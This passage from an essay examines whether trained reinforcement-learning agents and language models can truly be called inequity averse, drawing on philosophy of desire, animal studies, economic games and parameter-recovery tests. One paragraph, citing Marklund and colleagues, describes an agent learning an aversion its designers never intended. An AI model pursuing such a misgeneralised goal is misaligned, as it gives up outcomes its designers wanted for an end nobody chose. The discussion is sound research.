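The parameter sweep by Hughes and colleagues was a small search of this type. If F is the group's harvest, then α = 5 and β = 0.05 are the values that led these particular learners to good harvests. The experiment with delayed penalties suggests that one of the limits these values made up for was the agents' difficulty with temporal credit assignment. A penalty chosen for that reason isn't evidence that anybody dislikes inequality, just as the bird's bonus isn't evidence that anybody likes novelty.

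The bird differs from an agent in Cleanup, though, because its reward for worms was the designer's own goal and the bird was just bad at learning from it. An agent in Cleanup that learns from its own apples has a good reason to leave the cleaning to others, and better learning would not remove it. The guilt penalty makes the consequences easier to learn, and it also changes which behaviour brings the most reward.

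Applying the framework properly means starting from the designer's goal. If the goal is a large harvest for the whole group, the most direct reward is the group's total, and ideal learners given that reward would need no guilt penalty. Real learners do badly with it because each gets credit for what the others did. The penalty makes up for this weakness when the alternative is rewarding the group's total, and it also changes the agents' incentives when the alternative is rewarding each agent for its own apples. A designer could want it for either reason without caring about equality.

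Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. The guilt penalty does this if its designers want apples and use equality to get them. An agent trained on it might still learn an aversion to inequity that its designers lack, treating equality as an end and giving up apples for it when that helps nobody.

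Something similar may have happened in animals. Singh and colleagues think it likely that evolution made play and exploration rewarding because they contributed to reproduction, even though a child at play is not trying to have descendants. In their simulation, an agent searched for food in two boxes on a small grid, and in one condition the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions they tried gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty when it had just opened a box. The agent therefore practised finding and opening the boxes while they were empty, and was ready when the food appeared.

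Hughes and colleagues cite a similar hypothesis about fairness, that evolution favoured it because it kept people cooperating. If so, the human dislike of inequality also began as a means to something else, yet people can still dislike inequality for its own sake. So the optimal-reward framework implies that we cannot infer a preference in the designer or the agent from a penalty in the code, but it does not show that the agent lacks one.

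### Can these agents have goals?

It would be odd to attribute an aversion to something that could not have goals. Butlin argued in 2022 that reinforcement learners can have goals. He starts from Dretske's conditions but finds them too weak, because AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, also satisfies them. AlexNet learns to output "panda" when it is in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, but it does not seem to pursue anything.

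Butlin explains that AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner's actions change what it will observe and which rewards it can still get, and it learns to exploit this. He proposes that a system is an agent if its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to how much they help it get later rewards. A system that can no longer learn still qualifies, because that earlier learning still explains what it does.

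On Butlin's account, the DeepMind agents remain agents after training, and their goal is whatever the learning process promoted, which is high subjective reward, including the penalties. An agent that grabs apples while far ahead may therefore be failing by a standard that applies to it. The apparent conflict with Turner comes from the two writers using the word "goal" differently. Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour differs from habit. An agent that cleans purely out of habit can have a goal in his sense, so his theory gives the guilty agents something to succeed or fail at but does not establish that they have an aversion.

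Suppose a programmer trained a second network to copy a guilty agent by showing it thousands of situations and the agent's action in each. The copy might act exactly like the original, but Butlin would not count it as an agent, because the theory depends on history. Daniel Dennett had already asked why Dretske's account requires the link between a state and a behaviour to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could have provided it. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement for the sake of argument, noting that thermostats and plants would otherwise qualify as agents.

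He also considers critics who would rather define action by what happens just before it, such as reasoning. He replies that this definition would miss the difference between AlexNet and a program that has learned to play Atari games, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. That is a fair reply about what makes something an agent, but it is less convincing for the name "inequity averse", which people use to predict how somebody will behave. If the original and the copy would respond to inequality in the same way in every situation, calling only one of them inequity averse would be a poor way to predict what either will do.

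In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin distinguishes this minimal agency from a more demanding form. He argues that systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons. The DeepMind agents learned without such a model, so his argument supports attributing only minimal agency to them.

### Which causal role?

According to the functional defence, we may use a psychological name for any state that plays the right causal role, whatever the state is made of. An octopus could be in pain even though its nervous system differs greatly from ours, and by the same reasoning a neural network could have an aversion. We can't use this defence to decide whether the DeepMind agents have one without first specifying what role an aversion plays, and philosophers disagree about that.

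The agents come closest to having a real aversion under the theory in Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), which defines desire by its role in learning. To want something is to represent it and thereby treat it as a reward, and to be averse to something is to represent it and thereby treat it as a punishment. For Schroeder, a reward is something that tends to produce a particular learning signal, an idea he takes from computational theories of reinforcement learning. He argues that in people this signal comes from the brain's dopamine system. He treats actions and feelings as typical effects of desire, not as part of what desire is.

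During training, unequal smoothed rewards lower the subjective reward, and the resulting signal makes the behaviour that led to them less likely. This is very nearly what Schroeder's theory requires for an aversion. The remaining question is whether the agent itself treats inequality as a punishment or something outside it does. If we count only the network as the agent, the punishment comes from outside. But Singh and colleagues point out that an animal's reward signals all originate inside the animal, so what reinforcement learning calls the environment includes part of the animal's own body. If we likewise count the code that compares the smoothed rewards as part of the DeepMind agent, and accept that this code represents inequality, the agent has an aversion while it is training.

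On Schroeder's theory, the agent's aversions would also end with training, when the learning signal stops, even though its behaviour would stay the same. Some will see this as a reason to reject the theory. A defender can reply that the agent has kept the habits its aversion produced, as people sometimes keep saving money after they have stopped wanting to be rich.

*Reinforcement learning* (2022), a guide for philosophers of mind, argues that principles from the field can improve accounts of desire, which is another reason to take the link between desire and learning seriously. The theory also makes the brain scans by Tricomi and colleagues more relevant to whether people have an aversion than any number of refused offers, because the scans found a response to inequality in regions that process rewards.

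Dispositional theories define desire by its effects on action. In a common version, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A person who is averse to being ahead will then tend to do what she thinks will shrink her lead. An agent can have such an aversion even after training has ended, but only if it reduces its lead by different means in different circumstances, including some that it did not encounter in training. An agent that only cleans dirty water is disposed to clean water, which is not enough to count as an aversion to being ahead.

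The 2018 results leave this open. Guilty agents cleaned the river in Cleanup and gave apples away in the button games. This could reflect a single disposition if the same agents did both, but each game probably had its own agents, trained from scratch. In that case, the results show only that the same penalty can produce different behaviours in training. Tests on finished agents would be needed to show that a single policy can adapt to different circumstances.

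To take what Dennett calls the intentional stance is to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if this reliably works, the thing really does have those beliefs and desires. This resembles Friedman's as-if argument, but Friedman used predictive success to excuse an assumption that might be false, whereas Dennett thinks the right kind of predictive success makes the attribution true.

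By this standard, the answer can differ between agents. "It dislikes being behind" is a useful description of the envious agent in Harvest, because it lets us predict that the agent will fine others that take too many apples. The same description fails for the low earners that Demir and colleagues trained, which stopped moving. For a guilty agent in Cleanup, "it cleans when the river is dirty" might predict everything that "it dislikes being ahead" does, and we would then have no reason to mention inequality.

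Other philosophers and psychologists hold that an aversion must involve feeling. Singh and colleagues describe the old hedonic theories of motivation, which explain behaviour by feelings of pleasantness and unpleasantness. If an aversion to inequality is an unpleasant feeling about it, the name fits the agents only if they are conscious, and the training results give no evidence either way.

According to Butlin's 2026 talk, an experience that feels good or bad must also pick something out, such as an action or a situation, and motivate a response that amounts to an evaluation of it. For example, someone who touches a bruise and pulls her hand away has evaluated the touch as bad. In his contrasting case, past conditioning causes a person to turn left whenever she reaches a certain junction, but she does not thereby evaluate anything. An agent that cleans out of habit is like this second person,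 no matter how many penalties went into forming the habit.

Butlin tentatively adds that such a state should feed into further thinking and not cause an action directly. He considers the value network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network rates positions that might arise, and its ratings affect which move the program makes. The critic in the DeepMind agents also rates situations, giving lower ratings to those that will bring penalties. These ratings contribute to learning during training, which Butlin includes among the ways an experience might motivate a response, but no action depends on them afterwards. So if anything in these agents were a candidate for a bad feeling about inequality, it would be the critic during training, and it would still need to be conscious.

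Butlin rejects the argument that only living things could have good and bad feelings, because animals have such feelings about events outside their own bodies, and an artificial system could replicate the internal processes behind them. He also doubts that reward training is the only possible source of these feelings. Some language models have internal states that seem to represent things as good or bad and affect which tasks the models choose. Butlin thinks these states come more from the character the model has learned to play than from reinforcement learning.

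A theory that says aversion requires feeling would also exclude some of the people whom economists call inequity averse. Someone might split $10 equally on principle, even though she would feel no discomfort at keeping it all. She has no aversion under this theory, but Fehr and Schmidt's calibration would assign her a β of 0.6.

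## What tests could show that an artificial agent is inequity averse?

Researchers could test trained agents for inequity aversion in much the same way that biologists test monkeys. Biologists cannot ask a monkey whether it objects to unequal treatment, so for more than twenty years they have tested inequity aversion against other explanations of the same behaviour.

This work began in 2003, when Brosnan and de Waal put two capuchin monkeys in adjacent cages, where each could hand a token to an experimenter in exchange for food. In some trials both monkeys received a piece of cucumber. In others one received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, while its neighbour still got cucumber. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* recounts that the neighbour then refused to trade or rejected the cucumber.

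Many later studies kept this accept-or-reject design. The animal can complete a small task and take the food, or refuse, and researchers compare how often it refuses with and without a better-rewarded partner. They have reported inequity aversion in species including chimpanzees, macaques, marmosets and crows.

Biologists call an animal inequity averse if it reacts badly to getting less than its partner, which is not what the term means in economics. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that a refusal narrows the gap in the ultimatum game but widens it in most animal experiments, because the partner keeps its reward. Suppose a monkey is offered a piece of cucumber worth 1 while its partner gets a grape worth 3. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, accepting the cucumber has a utility of 1 − 2α and refusing it has a utility of −3α, where α is the strength of the monkey's envy. Accepting is better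 by 1 + α, so a more envious monkey has more reason to take the cucumber, and a monkey that refuses is not maximising this utility.

### Disappointed monkeys

The monkey might also refuse because it has just seen a grape, and cucumber looks worse by comparison. Or it might be disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it a grape and didn't. Neither explanation depends on what the other monkey gets.

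To separate these explanations, researchers added trials in which they put the grape in an empty cage, or showed a grape to both monkeys and then gave both of them cucumber. The monkey again sees better food that it doesn't get, but no other monkey is better off. If it refuses the cucumber just as often, the partner's good luck cannot be the reason.

In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) combined the original data from 23 of the 30 studies that met their criteria, covering 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. They estimated how each condition changed the odds of refusal (refusals per acceptance), allowing for differences between species, studies and individual animals.

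| Comparison, all species | Studies | Animals | Change in log-odds of refusal (95% interval) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner does better, against all other conditions | 23 | 302 | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 1.29 |
| Better food on show, against no better food | 23 | 302 | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 1.67 |
| Partner does better, against better food only on show | 17 | 244 | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 1.00 |

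Seeing better food made refusals more likely, and whether a partner then received that food made no measurable difference. The comparison in the top row is the only one Ritov and colleagues planned before collecting the data, and its result is compatible with no effect.

The paper's title is well chosen, because finding no evidence for inequity aversion is weaker than showing that animals lack it. The interval in the bottom row is still consistent with a better-rewarded partner raising the odds of refusal by about 40 percent. For capuchins alone, the same comparison uses data from 30 animals, and the odds could more than double. The analysis also excludes other kinds of experiment, including the research on dogs, which has often reported inequity aversion. However, Ritov and colleagues cite studies that used equivalent procedures with people and did find an effect of the partner's reward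 beyond disappointment, so the design can detect a response to inequality.

### An agent that refuses $3

Inequity aversion and disappointment both predict refusals in the original experiment, but they predict different behaviour when the grape is placed in an empty cage. A test for a trained agent also needs a situation where their predictions differ.

Suppose a designer trains a responder with α = 1 on ultimatum games in which the players always divide $10 in whole dollars. Under the formula, it should refuse $3, because 3 − 4 = −1, and accept $4, because 4 − 2 = 2. An agent that simply refuses anything under $4 makes the same choice for every possible offer. Nobody can tell from play in these games whether an agent responds to the gap between the shares or only to the size of its own share.

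The two explanations predict different choices if the agent and the proposer each get $3. There is no gap between their payoffs, so the formula gives a utility of 3 and the agent should accept. If it is following the learned rule, it will still refuse.

| Agent's share and proposer's share | After a refusal | Aversion with α = 1 | "Refuse anything under 4" | "Refuse less than a third of the total" |
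|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | both get 0 | refuse (−1 against 0) | refuse | refuse |
| 3 and 3 | both get 0 | accept (3 against 0) | refuse | accept |
| 5 and 12 | both get 0 | refuse (−2 against 0) | accept | refuse |
| 3 and 7 | agent gets 0, proposer keeps 7 | accept (−1 against −7) | refuse | refuse |

One such test is not enough, as the last column shows. A rule of refusing any offer below a third of the total gives the same choices as the formula whenever a refusal leaves both players with nothing, however large the sum. To tell the rule from the formula, researchers have to let the proposer keep his share after a refusal, which puts the agent in the position of the monkey with the cucumber.

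### Tests for the agents of 2018

Artificial agents are easier to test than monkeys in some respects. Researchers can stop an agent's training, copy the agent and put the copies in situations that differ in a single detail. If the training continued, the agent might learn the right answer during the test.

One test would be to take an agent trained in Cleanup with a penalty for being ahead and put it in a field where the water always stays clean. Cleaning is now pointless, but the agent can still reduce its lead by leaving apples for the others. An agent that is averse to being ahead should eat less when it has a lead, whereas one that has only learned to clean dirty water should eat the same amount whether or not it has a lead. A failure would count against an aversion only if the agent otherwise played competently, since it might fail just because the map is unfamiliar.

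The agents of Hughes and colleagues also allow a more precise test, because they receive everyone's smoothed rewards as numbers. Researchers could show an agent the same dirty river twice and change only those numbers. In one version the agent has 6 and the other four have 1 each, and in the other all five have 2. The total is 10 both times because the agent might otherwise infer from a low total that apples are scarce and the river needs cleaning. An agent that responds to its lead should clean more when it has 6.

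A third test would remove the partner but leave the agent's own payoff unchanged. In Take apples, the envious agent presses a button that destroys the apples in its neighbour's room. Researchers could remove the neighbour and leave the apples. Nobody would then be ahead of the agent, so the agent would have no reason to press the button out of envy. If it still pressed as often as before, its behaviour would not depend on a neighbour's earnings.

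People do not pass this kind of test perfectly either. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues in which responders refused a computer's unequal offers less often than a person's, but still refused many of them. Inequity aversion cannot explain those refusals, because no person would have received the larger share. It would therefore be unreasonable to require an agent never to press the button in an empty game, but it should press it less often.

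### Parameter recovery

With an agent, researchers can also do something that is impossible with people, which is to compare the weights they infer from its choices with the weights its designer built in. This is called parameter recovery. Researchers offer the finished agent many choices and look for the weights that make its actual choices most likely. Since few agents choose with perfect consistency, the usual assumption is that the probability of choosing option x is

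P(x) = exp(u(x)/λ) / Σ exp(u(x′)/λ)

where u is the utility, the sum runs over all the available options and λ measures noise. When λ is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best option, and when λ is very large, it chooses almost at random.

The method always returns some weights, even for an agent that ignores other players. Suppose an agent refuses any offer under $4. In games with $10 to divide, its refusal of $3 implies an α of at least 0.75, and its acceptance of $4 implies an α of at most 2. A designer who had built in α = 1, which falls in that range, would conclude that the test had worked. The test therefore has to include choices, such as the $3 for each player, where inequity aversion and other rules predict different behaviour.

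For the 2018 agents, the β that a fit should return depends on which formula is fitted. Their code may contain a β of 0.05, but because the penalty builds up over many steps, the effective β is about 1.44 with the settings that Wang and colleagues used. Fitting the 1999 formula to each agent's final number of apples should give a value closer to 1.44, at least for agents with a lasting lead. To recover 0.05, researchers would have to fit the version with smoothed rewards.

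Hughes and colleagues did not report a fit of this kind. McKee and colleagues came closer when they compared their agents' behaviour with the target angles built into the reward, and found it somewhat more selfish than those targets. Researchers have gone further with large language models, which are trained to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some infer utility weights from a model's choices, as economists do with people. Others train a model on a chosen utility function and then observe its behaviour.

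### Inferring weights from language models

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play six versions each of an ultimatum game, a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. From 50 rounds of simulated play, they estimated an α (envy) of 0.04 and a β (guilt) of 0.61, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for 112 people who had played the same games. If we take these numbers literally, GPT-4o has almost no envy and more than twice as much guilt as people.

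GPT-4o's choices can also be explained without inequity aversion. When the other player had cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated 98 percent of the time, almost regardless of the payoffs. In the version where defecting was most tempting, cooperation gave both players 45 points, while defection gave GPT-4o 90 and the other player 10. With β = 0.61, defecting has a utility of 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41.2, so the formula narrowly favours cooperation, and it does so more clearly in the other five versions. But a fixed rule of answering cooperation with cooperation fits all six versions equally well. If mutual cooperation gave each player only 35 points, the formula would predict defection and the rule would not, but Lu and colleagues did not include such a version.

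They cautiously present their estimates as a summary of behaviour, not as the model's true preferences. They suspect that GPT-4o may be applying a rule such as "cooperate when possible". They also tested two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which almost never cooperated but did accept offers in the ultimatum game. A high β therefore applies at most to the particular models that show it.

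*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar imbalance between guilt and envy. Models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families gave away more than people do in the dictator game. As responders in the ultimatum game, all the models except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than people do, and GPT accepted offers as low as $1 in all 100 simulations. These models appear to have much more guilt than envy, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody has more guilt than envy.

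*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) derives β from a model's average offer in the ultimatum game. This measure mixes guilt with the fear of a refusal, which plays no part in a dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) used games of that kind. Most of the models tested favoured equal splits, and fitting the Fehr–Schmidt formula to their choices gave a stronger aversion to inequality than experiments usually find in people. But the models moved towards maximising their own payoff when the prompt hid the social context, and also when the researchers used control vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to push its output in a chosen direction.

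Cook and colleagues take these shifts as a sign that the models' preferences are malleable. That is a reasonable conclusion about the control vectors, but the shift caused by hiding the social context could also support calling the models inequity averse. If the new wording no longer reveals that somebody else receives the rest of the money, it works like removing the partner, and an agent that is averse to inequality between people should stop splitting equally. A shift between two wordings that both make clear who gets what would count against the name.

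A test also has to make the agent choose between an equal split and the largest total. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah told several models to allocate resources fairly. The models tended to choose what was best for the group as a whole over what gave everybody the same.

### The same models in questionnaires and games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They tested three recent open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, with fifteen sets of questions about dividing money or helping the environment. Many came from research on people, including Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test. The models also played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they knew: a public-goods game, a game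 in which players pay to avoid a shared loss, and a game about using up a common resource.

Abels and colleagues fitted one utility function to all of these choices. It includes a weight for the environment, but the part about money has the form

U = (1 − a) · X + a · Y − q · |X − Y|

where X is the model's payoff, Y is the partner's, a is the share of concern that goes to the partner and q is the penalty on any gap, here measured relative to the weight on money. This is the Fehr–Schmidt formula for two players in different notation. Collecting the terms for each case gives β = q + a when the model is ahead and α = q − a when it is behind. The penalty q is therefore the average of α and β.

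The fitted model also allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action, and occasional random choices. Otherwise, such behaviour could look like a preference. For example, a low contribution to a common pot might come from selfishness or from a failure to think more than one round ahead.

Without instructions about what to value, none of the three models showed inequity aversion. Their q was close to zero in both the questions and the games. In the questions, a was about one half, which corresponds to a β of about 0.5 and an α of about −0.5. A model with these weights gives up money to somebody poorer, but it also favours giving more to somebody who is already richer. It is maximising the total, and Kerschbamer's test would count it as altruistic. In the games, a was also close to zero, so the models looked selfish.

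This contrasts with the strong aversion that Cook and colleagues found. It is hard to know why, because the models and tasks differed. Economists have had the same trouble with people, whose weights from one task often predict their choices in another poorly. When Abels and colleagues used the answers to the questions to predict choices in the last round of each game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. Weights and habits fitted in one game still helped somewhat to predict choices in the other games. That is better evidence for a lasting disposition than a good fit to one set of choices, although the disposition it supports here is mostly concern for one's own payoff.

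Abels and colleagues then told the models what to value, using 24 descriptions in ordinary language, and checked whether the fit recovered the intended weights. This is a form of parameter recovery in which the weights come from an instruction instead of a reward. The researchers scaled the weight on inequality from −1, for caring only about making payoffs unequal, to 1, for caring only about making them equal. The estimates from the games averaged −0.988 and 0.982 at these extremes. Recovery was worse in between, where an intended weight of −0.5 was estimated as −0.27.

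To score this well in three different games, a model has to reduce the gap between players' payoffs in different ways, which it could not do through a fixed habit such as cleaning dirty water. On a dispositional theory, a model prompted to reduce inequality has a fairly good claim to be called inequity averse, but only while that instruction is in its prompt. The same model pursues inequality just as reliably when told to, and it gives the gap almost no weight when it has no instructions.

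### Training a language model on a utility function

Training can make a change that does not depend on the prompt in this way. Lu and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of the prisoner's dilemma. In one set, the answers maximised the player's own expected payoff. In the other, they followed a utility function that gives half its weight, κ, to the Kantian question of how well the player would do if the other player acted the same way. Neither function includes envy or guilt, so the study was not an attempt to build an inequity-averse model. But Lu and colleagues fitted the weights on envy, guilt and the Kantian question again after training, which shows how well fitting recovers the weights used in training.

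| | α (envy) | β (guilt) | κ (Kantian concern) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested training, built in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested training, recovered | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Kantian training, built in | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kantian training, recovered | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Most of the weights moved in the intended direction, but the Kantian model's estimated β was 0.44 even though its training examples contained no guilt. An economist who saw only the last row would say that this model feels more guilt than the average person. The standard error is only 0.02, so more data of the same kind would not remove the discrepancy with the training examples. Some of it may be left over from the original GPT-4o, and some may come from fitting the model's choices to a formula that doesn't suit them.

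Lu and colleagues also tested the models on tasks unlike their training. They asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, its willingness to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers to save more lives. The self-interested model's answer averaged 87.5 when the passenger beside it was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The Kantian model gave 67 and 66. Lu and colleagues attribute this consistency to the Kantian training, but GPT-4o without that training gave 71 and 66, so the training may have contributed little.

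The models also set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Self-interested sellers who meet only once would both charge 1.47, while the two would earn the most together if both charged 1.93. A seller who asks what would happen if the other did the same should charge more than 1.47, because both earn more when both raise their prices. But the Kantian model charged less than the self-interested one, and well below 1.47 when the prompt encouraged competition. The training had changed its behaviour in a new task, but in the opposite direction from what the utility function predicts. The model may have learned a broader idea of moral conduct, in which a good seller doesn't overcharge customers.

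Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used reinforcement learning for the same purpose. They trained a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two moral theories, one that judges actions by whether they break a rule and one that judges them by their consequences for everybody. The model applied what it had learned to other games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned anything general, and makes a related criticism of Lu and colleagues' work.

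*Pedagogical Games* reports transfer to settings less similar to the training. Its training games consisted only of numbers, with no moral language, yet the trained model took up to 35 percent fewer harmful actions in unrelated settings. This happened only after training on repeated public-goods games, not after training on two-player reciprocity games.

A language model trained on the Fehr–Schmidt formula might also become more generous in unrelated tasks. That would support calling it cooperative, or less harmful, but "inequity averse" is a narrower claim, and generosity alone would not show that the model had learned to dislike inequality. Charness and Rabin gave their students a choice that would help to distinguish the two. A model with a positive α, the formula's weight on having less than others, should choose 400 for each player, while a model that had only become kinder would keep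 its 400 and let the other player have 750.
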